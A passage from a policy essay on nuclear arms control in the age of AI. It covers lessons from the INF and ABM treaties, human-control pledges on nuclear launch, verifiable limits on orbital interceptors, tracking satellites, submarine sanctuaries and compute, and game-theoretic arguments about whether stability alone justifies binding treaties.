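Political changes made the INF Treaty possible. The missiles had changed little since the failed talks of 1983, but Gorbachev's government now accepted on-site inspection, agreed to leave out British and French weapons, and stopped making a deal conditional on limits to SDI. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Gorbachev often improvised compromises without consulting his experts. NATO's decision to deploy its missiles also gave the Soviet Union something to gain from a total ban.

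Better relations helped produce the INF Treaty, so the treaty doesn't fully explain the calmer years that followed. But better relations alone might not have eliminated the SS-20s. The Soviet General Staff disliked the agreement and valued the SS-20s in Asia as protection against China and American bases. Without the treaty, the Soviet Union could have stored them until relations worsened. Instead, it destroyed its last declared SS-20 in May 1991, and Russia had to develop new missiles when it wanted that capability back. The United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014.

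The INF Treaty also improved crisis stability, but only partly. It removed the Pershing II, but not the submarines that could strike just as quickly from close to the coast. It also removed the SS-20, whose mobility had helped protect it from a first strike. The ban probably helped overall because both countries kept many other weapons that could survive an attack. For a small nuclear state, giving up mobile missiles could make crises less stable.

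### What carries over to software and sensors

| Feature of the treaties | Applied to sensors, satellites and interceptors | Applied to software |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on numbers and locations | Works for large equipment | Copies cost almost nothing and can run in many places |
| Bans on a whole type of deployment | Works for interceptors in orbit, if both sides can identify them | One program can serve permitted and banned systems |
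| Limits on testing | Works for flight tests | Much of the testing can happen in simulation |
| Limits on radar size and direction | Works, but better software makes each radar more capable | No close equivalent |
| Destruction in front of inspectors | Works, because rebuilding takes time | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |
| Inspectors at factory gates | Works for large items | A program can leave through a cable |
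| A promise to discuss new technology | Possible, but either side can block agreement | The same |

The limit on radars shows how software can weaken a rule about hardware. In a search radar, software that recognises a signal 6 decibels weaker has about the same effect as quadrupling the power. A radar at the treaty's limit of three million could then search as well as an older one rated at twelve million, though its appearance from space would not change. Inspectors could still measure its power and antenna, but they would learn less from those measurements about what the radar could do.

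Fujimoto and Benz see a similar gap between the physical measurements arms control has relied on and the tools available for AI. An INF inspector could point a detector at a missile and compare the reading with an agreed standard. Researchers examine a neural network's internal workings to try to identify what it has learned, but experts do not yet agree on how to interpret the results. Even with a perfect tool, inspectors would have to examine the program that a country actually used in war, and the country could replace that program after they left.

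The difficulty is greater because private companies develop much of the technology and progress is rapid. A treaty can take years to negotiate, as the INF Treaty did, and the systems that prompted the talks might be obsolete before anyone signed it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history, and argues that such differences do not make the comparison useless. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. By that standard, the most useful lesson is that the treaties' methods suit the equipment that AI needs to threaten a nuclear arsenal much better than they suit AI itself.

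The old numerical limits would need to change even where the methods still work. 100 interceptors could engage 25 warheads if four were fired at each. Twenty-five warheads would have been a small share of those on American submarines in 1972, but it is more than two-thirds of the 36 that China would have at sea if half of its missile submarines were on patrol. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons counted launchers, which let both sides keep adding warheads. A limit on the number of satellites could fail in the same way if each satellite became able to watch more ground.

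The ABM Treaty protected satellites from interference because both countries needed them to check compliance. Few satellites at the time could track mobile missiles well enough to threaten them, so this protection did little to help a first strike. Today, a radar satellite that can count banned launchers may also be able to track legal ones for a first strike. If a country jammed that satellite, its rival would have trouble telling whether it was hiding a violation or protecting its ability to strike back ("What a new agreement could limit, and how it could be checked").

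## What a new agreement could limit, and how it could be checked

States have talked far more about who may launch a nuclear weapon than about the equipment that would help a first strike succeed, although the equipment is much easier to check. No treaty now limits interceptors in orbit, submarine hunting or satellites that track mobile launchers. A new agreement could include any of six limits.

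| Candidate limit | Danger it addresses | What a rival could observe | Legitimate use lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must authorise every nuclear launch | Machine-made mistakes and automated threats | Published procedures, but little else | Automatic retaliation as insurance against an attack on leaders |
| Few or no interceptors in orbit | Interception of the missiles that survive a first strike | Launches, orbits and flight tests | Defence against a small attack, such as one by North Korea |
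| Fewer radar satellites, and no drones near mobile missiles | Continuous tracking of launchers | Satellites, their radar signals, and drones | Tracking of tanks and ships |
| No submarine hunting in agreed waters | Loss of missile submarines kept near home | Some intruders, through the defender's own sensors | Pursuit of attack submarines in wartime |
| No interference with nuclear command and control | A launch by leaders who fear losing contact with their forces | Satellites that approach other satellites, and some jamming | Attacks on systems that also serve conventional forces |
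| Less computing for military research | A sudden breakthrough, or much cheaper weapons | Large data centres and chip factories | Research on warning, defence and civilian problems |

### Pledges of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024) point out in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that this affirmation echoed an earlier joint document by the United States, Britain and France. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by seven nuclear powers and none by Israel or North Korea.

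| Government | Date | What it says people will control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| Britain and France | August 2022, with the United States | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| China | November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems, with people bearing ultimate responsibility |
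| India | February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of 2024 | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |

The wording affects what each pledge rules out. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. The American, British and French pledge also covers the information behind the decision, so it might rule out a warning program whose output no officer examines. Under the Pentagon's definition, a human "in the loop" must select and authorise each target. A person "on the loop" can stop the system but doesn't have to approve anything, so a launch could go ahead if nobody intervened in time. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports little clarity about what governments mean by such terms. Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition.

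In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A policy set in law is slightly stronger than a statement in a speech, but a later Congress could change it without asking any other country.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies that put this into effect. The resolution is not binding, and every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States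 and Russia had already voted against it in committee. Both countries also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but this time it warned of "a global governance regime".

President Donald Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. In September 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement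 covers much more than nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

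### Turning a pledge into tests

A government could keep any of these pledges while giving its president eight minutes and a single summary written by a computer. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, therefore proposes "firebreaks", specific barriers in command systems that prevent an escalation without human approval:

- AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority.
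- AI would not select targets for nuclear war plans, or choose new ones during a nuclear war.
- Nuclear states would report regularly to a standing group of experts on their use of AI in command systems and on their safeguards.

Each state could test some of these itself. For example, a state could require its officers to catch at least 90 percent of the false alarms that examiners plant in exercises. If they caught 29 in a row, the state could be 95 percent confident that they met this standard. For the same confidence in a 99 percent standard, they would have to catch 299 in a row. But such tests cover only part of the system. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command during a real crisis.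 The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project to list possible safeguards and test them in tabletop exercises.

A rival would have trouble confirming any of the results. An inspector who traced the cables out of a warning centre would learn how to cut them, so no government is likely to allow such an inspection. A state could also remove a forbidden connection for an inspection and restore it the next day.

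A state that automates its nuclear threats to make a rival back down has to tell the rival, so it can't break the rule in secret and still get the benefit. A state that automates them to guard against an attack on its leaders has less need to tell anyone. Russia's Perimeter system might not break the rule, because by most accounts a duty officer makes the final decision.

Some firebreaks would be harder to accept than others. Keeping warning software away from launch controls would sacrifice little, since the software could still alert people. The ban on AI selecting targets would sacrifice more, because it might prevent a president from using AI to skip targets that other weapons had already destroyed. A ban on all AI in nuclear command would be harder still. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* notes that simple forms of AI are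 already used in areas such as early-warning sensors.

Even with perfect compliance, a leader could still order a first strike with the help of controllable AI. Limiting that danger would require limits on the capabilities available for such a strike.

### Interceptors in orbit

An agreement could ban orbital interceptors, as the ABM Treaty did, or cap them at a number too small to be useful. The Congressional Budget Office's design needs 780 interceptors for each missile it engages. With a cap of 100, a country would have an interceptor ready for a given missile only about an eighth of the time. If it secretly doubled its force to 200, the figure would rise to about a quarter, still far too little to rely on after a first strike. A dangerous violation would take thousands of satellites and years of launches.

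The best way to cheat would be to disguise interceptors as something else. Telescopes and radar can follow a satellite's orbit, but they can't easily show what is inside it, and large constellations now offer plenty of cover. Physics makes the disguise harder. The share of an interceptor's mass that has to be propellant is at least

1 − e^(−Δv/vₑ)

where Δv is the speed it must gain and vₑ is the speed of its exhaust. For a gain of 4 km a second and an exhaust speed of 3 km a second, typical of a good chemical rocket, the share is about 74 percent. An inspector at the launch site who could weigh satellites and scan them for large fuel tanks would therefore have a good chance of spotting an interceptor. The owners of spy satellites would object, so the rule might have to allow inspectors to check for fuel without seeing the rest of the spacecraft.

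A ban on flight tests would add protection, because a leader would have little confidence in interceptors that had never hit a target. It would be most useful if it came before the American tests planned for 2027. A country could still practise some of the same manoeuvres by approaching its own satellites and calling it maintenance, but hitting a missile while its engines are burning is much harder to disguise.

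The main loss would be a possible defence against a small attack, though an agreement could leave the 44 American ground-based interceptors in place. Of the six limits, this one best combines importance with ease of checking.

### Satellites and drones that track launchers

A cap on radar satellites would be easy to monitor at first. Other countries can track the satellites' orbits, and because radar has to transmit, a ground receiver can record when a satellite is using it.

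Deciding which satellites count is harder. Suppose each side could have 20 radar satellites, which together passed over a launcher every 24 minutes, as in Lieber and Press's study of North Korea. If a warhead arrived 14 minutes after the end of such a gap, a launcher moving at 60 km/h since it was last seen could be anywhere within about 4,500 square kilometres. If one side also received data from 20 satellites belonging to companies or allies, the gap would shrink to 12 minutes and the area to about 2,100 square kilometres, without anyone having launched an illegal satellite. The cap would therefore have to cover commercial operators such as Finland's ICEYE, which also serve customers with no interest in nuclear weapons.

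Drones are simpler to limit. An agreement could keep surveillance drones a few hundred kilometres from areas where mobile launchers operate, and the defender could watch for intruders with its air defence radars. Stealth drones might still get through, but they would have to keep getting through for days or weeks to follow a whole force of launchers.

The agreement could also give each state a right to hide its launchers. Each state could camouflage them and jam radar satellites over certain areas, except on a few agreed days a year, when it would park them in the open for satellites to count. This would allow satellites to verify the treaty but make it harder to track the launchers for an attack during the rest of the year. The launchers would be more vulnerable while parked, so each state might display only some of them at a time. A state could keep undeclared launchers hidden on every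 counting day, so the rule would work better with inspectors at the factories, as in the INF Treaty.

Counting days would also support the freeze on strategic launchers that Kimball proposes for the five largest nuclear powers. According to Kimball, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has an estimated 550, including empty silos, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. Kimball argues that states could verify a freeze fairly easily with their own satellites and other remote sensors. A freeze would slow an arms race, but it would also prevent states from building more launchers, the most obvious response to better tracking. Without a limit on tracking, it could therefore leave a state with mobile missiles worse off in a crisis. Like the 1972 limit on launchers, it also wouldn't stop states from adding warheads.

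### Submarine sanctuaries

A sanctuary is an area of sea where one country's missile submarines can patrol and its rivals agree not to hunt them. For example, the agreement could bar foreign attack submarines, undersea drones and seabed sensors from part of the Barents Sea.

The defender, which benefits from the limit, would do most of the checking with sensors it already has in these waters. Cheating there is risky. In Stefanick's model, an intruder facing sensors three times as effective as its own has only about a 0.4 percent chance of detecting the defender first on four visits in a row. But the defender may not want to complain, because publishing the evidence would show the intruder which sensors had worked and how well.

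A simple ban on trailing, without a sanctuary, would be much weaker. When a submarine trails successfully, its target doesn't notice it. If the target does notice, the hunter can say the two happened to be on the same course.

The size of the sanctuary matters because an enemy would know to look there if the agreement broke down. In a sanctuary of 1 million square kilometres, a third of the area in Stefanick's example, the ten hunters would need about 60 days instead of 180 to have a 95 percent chance of finding a particular submarine. If the sanctuary were too small, a surprise violation could be more rewarding than an ordinary search.

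A large sanctuary could also shelter attack submarines between raids on shipping, unless the agreement kept them out. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would be reluctant to leave Chinese attack submarines alone in the South China Sea. Several other countries use and claim parts of that sea and would object to an agreement that treated it as China's. The Barents Sea is a more promising place to start.

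None of this restricts sonar software. An American submarine outside the boundary could use better software to hear farther into the sanctuary, so negotiators would need to include a buffer and widen it as detection improved.

### Nuclear command and control

A new agreement could ban jamming, physical attacks and cyberattacks on the satellites, radars and communications that a government needs to detect a nuclear attack and give orders. The aim would be to prevent a launch by a president who has lost contact with the nuclear forces.

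The physical part of the rule is fairly easy to check. Countries could declare which satellites are essential to nuclear command and agree not to bring other spacecraft within, for example, 100 km of them without notice. Radars and telescopes could detect a violation before any damage occurred.

A limit on cyberattacks would be hard to check. Software planted for spying may look much the same as software planted to shut a system down, and its owner can often change its purpose from a distance. A government that finds an intrusion may not know who is responsible. Even if it does, it may prefer to keep watching the intruder rather than publish the evidence. AI that is better at finding weaknesses in code would make intrusion easier, but could also help defenders repair those weaknesses first.

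The rule also needs a clear boundary between nuclear and conventional systems, but many American systems serve both purposes. An enemy would have to leave shared satellites alone even in a conventional war, so their owner could use the agreement to shield ordinary military operations. States could avoid this by putting nuclear communications on separate satellites, but that would be quite expensive.

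States can attack nuclear infrastructure with conventional weapons as well as cyberattacks. According to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), India attacked infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war. Both countries would have reason to define protected sites precisely, because a conventional strike near one could look like the start of a disarming attack.

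Even a rule that nobody can fully verify might help here. If both governments have said that interference is extremely dangerous, a commander has to ask permission before attempting it. The new channel for AI-related incidents could also let one government ask about a sudden failure before assuming it was an attack.

### Why software is harder to limit

Violations involving satellites, interceptors and submarines take time, so a rival that detects one early may have years to respond. But replacing the software on equipment a government already owns can take only hours, so this kind of violation may be complete before anyone suspects it.

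Inspecting a military system can also make it less effective. Counting missiles doesn't have this effect, but a navy that wanted to show that its program can't find a rival's submarines would have to let the rival study the program, and the rival might learn how to evade it. An owner may be just as reluctant to reveal a program that works badly, because it may want the rival to think the program works well.

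The purpose an agreement forbids may not appear in the program. Controllable AI makes this problem worse, because general-purpose software that reliably follows instructions can switch from finding fire engines to finding missile launchers without retraining.

Negotiators can partly avoid these problems by limiting the hardware that the software needs. For example, even the best program for guiding interceptors is useless to a country with no interceptors. Because better software can still make permitted equipment more capable, an agreement should allow the parties to revise its hardware limits.

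Less formal arrangements may suit software better. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time is right for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness instead of agreed cuts. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests limits that states impose on themselves, because agreements to restrict AI are hard to verify. Perry World House sees one advantage in the technology's origins in private companies, whose standards and testing practices are partly public. Diplomats could refer to these without exposing classified programmes. A promise to test warning software to a published standard would give rivals something specific to ask about, though it would not prove that the software was safe.

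### Computing limits and guarantees built into chips

A limit on computing would address the danger that one side's AI research produces a sudden breakthrough or, as Pimpale expects, makes weapons much cheaper. States could cap the number of advanced chips that armed forces and their contractors may use, or require them to declare large projects. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are used to design interceptors or medicines.

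Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a possible solution, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A flexHEG would put a small security processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could let others verify what the chip had done, or enforce rules about what it may do. A country might use flexHEGs to prove that a data centre had not exceeded an agreed limit on training, without handing over the models or data.

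Rivals would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to achieve this:

- **Checking an existing design.** This is quickest, but commercial designs are often not secure enough, and even an open design could contain a subtle weakness that someone planted.
- **Designing a new device together.** Every country could ask for the reasons behind each choice, which would make hidden weaknesses harder to introduce.
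- **Using two processors.** Each bloc would supply one, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. A country would then need to trust only its own processor and the enclosure around both.

Inspectors would also watch production and test a random sample of finished devices. If they test a share p of all devices, and n of them are compromised, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

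assuming that the test recognises every compromised device. With one device in 1,000 tested, inspectors have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices and a 95 percent chance of catching a batch of 3,000. Their chance of catching a single one is only 0.1 percent. Sampling is therefore useful against a country that wants to train a large model in secret, which takes many chips. It is little help against theft, because Aarne and Petrie warn that compromising one device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

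A country could also avoid the devices by using chips without them. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, while intelligence agencies search for secret ones. Older chips would still be a problem for years, and states would have to declare their stocks.

In April 2025, flexHEGs were still a proposal. Companies had developed security modules with some of the necessary features, mostly for commercial purposes, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan offered a starting point for the processor. The enclosure was the weakest part, because engineers understand physical tamper resistance less well than cryptography and can't prove mathematically that it works. Aarne and Petrie thought that a basic version of flexHEGs could expand fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer.

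For nuclear stability, a more basic limitation is that small amounts of computing would escape the system. Aarne and Petrie accept this, but argue that the system could still govern the most powerful models. That would help against research that needs huge data centres, but would do much less about a program that classifies sonar recordings, which a navy could probably train on a modest number of chips. A computing limit strict enough to prevent that training would also stop a great deal of civilian work, along with research on decoys and better early warning that would make a first strike less attractive.

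### Using AI to check agreements

AI can help enforce limits as well as evade them. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution called for states to explore how AI could improve verification, and experts met in February 2026 to discuss AI tools that could reduce nuclear dangers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The most obvious way to use AI in checking an agreement is to analyse satellite images. Software could compare pictures of thousands of sites and pick out new silos, unusual traffic at a missile factory or a satellite that has changed its orbit. If it checked 10,000 sites a month and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise ten false alarms a month. That would be dangerous in a system that warned of nuclear attack, but an inspection agency would have weeks to look at each site again, ask for an explanation or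 send someone to visit.

The same software could help to track legal launchers, so the safest arrangement would limit the data it receives instead of the program itself. Both sides could agree to give a shared program only images from counting days, at a resolution good enough to count parked launchers. Each side would still have its own satellites and better software at home, so this limit would keep inspections from adding to the existing danger but would not remove it.

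A program could also examine secret data and report only whether a country had broken a rule. It might check a satellite's design for a large fuel tank and give the inspectors a yes or no. The inspectors would learn less that could help in an attack, so the inspected country would have less reason to refuse. But both sides would have to be sure that the program was the one they had agreed on and that nobody had altered the computer running it. A trustworthy flexHEG could provide that assurance, and a handful of devices in inspection centres would be easier to build and guard than millions in data centres.

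## Whether stability alone justifies binding limits

The argument for limiting controllable AI on grounds of stability alone has four premises:

1. Controllable AI can weaken crisis stability or arms race stability.
2. States acting alone will not hold back enough to prevent this.
3. A binding agreement, meaning a treaty with legal obligations, can do better than the steps states take by themselves.
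4. The agreement's benefits exceed its costs.

All four could be true of interceptors in orbit even if some are false of sonar software, so the argument has to be made for a particular capability rather than for military AI as a whole.

An argument from stability also needs a standard for what counts as a benefit. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin say arms control should make war less likely, make it less destructive if it happens, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. These aims can conflict. A missile defence might save millions of lives in a war and still make the war more likely. An argument from stability alone covers the likelihood of war and much of the cost of preparing for it, but not how destructive the war would be, which is the main concern of people who favour damage limitation.

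Governments have rarely pursued arms control for a single purpose. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival, and argues that the Nixon administration combined all three aims when it negotiated the ABM Treaty. Requiring stability alone to justify binding limits is therefore a stricter standard than the ABM Treaty had to meet.

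### Premise 1: controllable AI can weaken stability

The danger to small nuclear states is fairly clear, because AI can help a richer enemy find a modest number of mobile launchers. The United States, Russia and China are much safer from a disarming strike over the next decade, but even a small risk can be enough to start an arms race. In the earlier example, a government had reason to build more missiles once it saw a 2 percent chance of being disarmed. So among the large powers, the premise is better supported for arms races than for crises.

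AI can also strengthen stability by preventing false alarms, helping a navy protect its own missile submarines and keeping communications working after an attack. These benefits would not always offset the danger from better tracking. In the threshold model, better tracking lowered by about four-fifths the risk of attack at which a government would strike, so better warning would have to reduce the government's fear of attack by the same proportion to cancel that out. A limit on all military AI would remove the benefits along with the dangers, so this premise supports only limits on capabilities that mainly help an attacker.

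### Premise 2: states acting alone will not hold back enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual case for racing to build AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore races, although both would prefer that neither did.

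Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because they think racing is so dangerous that it is a bad choice even for the likely winner. Part of that danger comes from AI escaping human control, so their argument is weaker when AI is controllable.

However, rivals make this choice again every year. Suppose a country that races in secret gets 4 a year until its rival finds out, after which both race and get 2 each a year. If the country values each year at 90 percent of the one before, holding back is better as long as the rival would find out within six years. At 80 percent, the rival would have to find out within three years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so these periods are illustrative.

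States can therefore show restraint without a treaty when they can see what their rivals are building. Russia, for example, says it is keeping to the old New START limits. But a state can change course without notice, and its rivals have to plan for that. Restraint also depends on a state being worse off if it is caught cheating, and a state that could disarm its rival before the rival noticed would have little to fear from being caught.

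### Premise 3: an agreement can do better

A treaty can define what counts as a violation and give each side access that spying would not. But access has its own dangers, according to Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They model a state that could secretly arm and a rival that watches it. If the rival can watch without help, and small losses from delay are ignored, a deal holds when

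[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the benefit the deal creates, which the cheater loses if the deal collapses.
- G is what the new weapons would gain the cheater, compared with being caught and punished.
- k is the cost of the attempt.

The left side is the cheater's expected loss, which includes the penalty after a successful programme because success also brings it to light. The right side is the cheater's expected gain. Suppose S is 100, G is 500 and k is 5. If secret arming has a 5 percent chance of succeeding each year, the rival needs a 16 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the rival needs a 94 percent chance.

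Inspectors can raise the chance of detecting cheating, but they may also learn how to attack the country they inspect. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal is possible only if some level of access would expose cheating without endangering the inspected country.

Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

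Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors because shipyards took years to build them in plain view. They failed to limit air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to military production, so a deal would have required inspections, and the British Admiralty feared inspectors would discover that some of its stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level". In the Cold War, a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, once satellites could check it. For the INF Treaty, the United States first demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower access.

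These three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They are strong evidence that the trade-off is common, but weaker evidence that it is the main reason arms control fails, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases instead of sampling them.

Applied to AI, the theory favours limits on large equipment. Interceptors in orbit resemble battleships, since they are visible and take years to deploy in useful numbers. A program that tracks submarines is more like an interwar aircraft factory, and a nuclear warning centre is like Saddam's security office, because inspecting the program or the centre would help a rival defeat it. According to an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, the trade-off for AI is worst where states cannot monitor each other from outside and where permitted and forbidden work share a building.

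Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party, better sensors and more open societies should help. Iraq shows how hard it is to find a third party that both sides trust. Better sensors would help verify limits on interceptors, but they are part of the danger to mobile launchers.

### Why states wait, and why a leader might sign

Most arms control covers weapons that at least one side already has. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) attributes this to secrecy. The first state to develop a technology hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it. Rivals hide their work too, so the leader cannot tell how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win. Canfil supports this theory with a formal model, data on agreements since 1850, and the little-known cases of weather weapons and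 deep-sea launch systems.

Perry World House, citing Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap*, also mentions that states want to stay flexible while still adopting a technology. Both motives apply to military AI, so governments will probably become interested in limits on tracking software only after several of them have it.

Pimpale's more basic objection is that a state with a large lead in AI has no incentive to join a treaty from which only its rival would gain, and that past treaties worked only when both sides made similar sacrifices. Each side does have to gain from a treaty, but the INF Treaty shows that their sacrifices don't have to be equal. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States because it wanted the Pershing II gone.

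A leader can gain from its lead even if the lead makes the rival more dangerous. Suppose again that disarming the rival is worth 50 units and a nuclear war is a loss of 1,000. If the lead frightens the rival into launch on warning, and this adds one percentage point to the chance of nuclear war, the leader loses 10 units on average. The lead is then worth keeping only if it has more than a 20 percent chance of becoming usable. If the rival's fear adds only a tenth of a point, any chance above 2 percent is enough. The lead would be worth more if it could also win concessions without a war.

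Pimpale's objection therefore holds for a leading state that is confident of staying ahead and unconcerned about its rival's reaction. Canfil finds that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that expect to lose their lead soon. The United States may be in that position with orbital interceptors, since China could eventually build them too.

### Unequal terms and cheating

A treaty can also make an existing advantage permanent. If the nuclear powers froze their stockpiles at January 2026 levels, the United States would have about six times as many warheads as China, and Russia about seven times as many. China would have little reason to accept this unless it got something in return.

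The United States and China could trade limits on different kinds of weapon, such as American orbital interceptors and Chinese warheads. This might be easier than cutting existing American weapons, because each side would give up something it plans to build instead of something it already has. President Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that China would stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He called such a cut "a hard thing", although it would leave the United States with nearly three times China's current stockpile.

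Sceptics worry more about cheating. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that the United States is "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile supports this, since the United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the INF Treaty but stayed in it until 2019.

But some violations matter more than others. The Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty without giving the Soviet Union a useful national defence. An analysis in War on the Rocks draws on many past agreements to argue that arms control is possible even in tense times and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. A sensible rule is to limit a capability only if the largest violation a state could hide would be too small to threaten a second strike. An agreement on interceptors could meet this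 test, but one on software probably couldn't.

### Three nuclear peers

Perry World House doubts that negotiators can adapt the Cold War model to three nuclear peers with unresolved political disputes. One problem arises if each country insists on having at least as many warheads as the other two combined. If their arsenals are x, y and z, adding x ≥ y + z and y ≥ x + z gives z ≤ 0, so the third country can't have any warheads. The United States faces a version of this problem if it wants to match Russia and China together.

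The problem is smaller if each country wants only a secure second strike, because all three can have one at once. It is also smaller for orbital interceptors, because if a treaty allowed each country only a few, two countries that pooled theirs would still have far too few to rely on after a first strike.

A treaty with more parties is also more fragile. If each party has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any given year, and a single departure ends the treaty, a two-party treaty has a 36 percent chance of lasting ten years and a three-party treaty has a 21 percent chance. Negotiators could reduce this danger by letting the remaining parties continue with looser limits.

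### Cheaper ways to protect a deterrent

A state that fears for its missiles can hide them better without its rival's agreement. In the earlier example, spending 20 units on decoys and harder-to-find missiles removed 80 percent of the danger. If that protection were permanent, a treaty would add little. But if the rival improved its search every five years, the state would have to spend another 20 units each time, or 80 over 20 years. A treaty that stopped the search from improving could save 60 of those units.

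Small nuclear states may be unable to afford enough decoys and may choose launch on warning because it is cheap, which endangers other countries too. Unilateral protection is therefore the better first step for a large power that can hide its forces. Treaties are more useful where hiding forces is expensive or where states would otherwise adopt faster launch.

Governments can also choose agreements that are less demanding than a treaty.

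| Measure | What it can do | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Political pledge, such as a promise of human control | Set a public standard and give officials grounds to object | A later leader can drop it, and rivals usually can't check it |
| Hotline or incident channel | Let one government ask about an alarm before reacting | Each side's ability to attack |
| Notification of tests and exercises | Prevent a rival from mistaking them for an attack | The weapons themselves |
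| Binding limit | Keep a capability small and define violations | Motives for war, and the right to withdraw |

The first three are quicker to arrange and require less inspection. They work best against misunderstanding. In Arms Control Today, Kimball calls the human-control principle necessary but insufficient, and wants the nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to it. He also wants them to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, a step any of them could take alone.

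Hotlines and treaties can also reinforce each other. Suppose a government has a 90 percent chance of disarming its rival and puts the risk of being attacked at 30 percent. In the threshold model, it strikes if its estimate of that risk is above 5.5 percent, so it still strikes if a hotline call halves the estimate to 15 percent. If a treaty instead reduces its chance of success to 70 percent, the threshold rises to 26.5 percent, and it still strikes because its estimate remains at 30 percent. With both the call and the treaty, it waits because its estimate of 15 percent is below the 26.5 percent threshold.

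### The nuclear powers' positions in late 2026

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Kimball, 2026) criticises Trump for letting the treaty expire in February without trying to negotiate a successor. In May, the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

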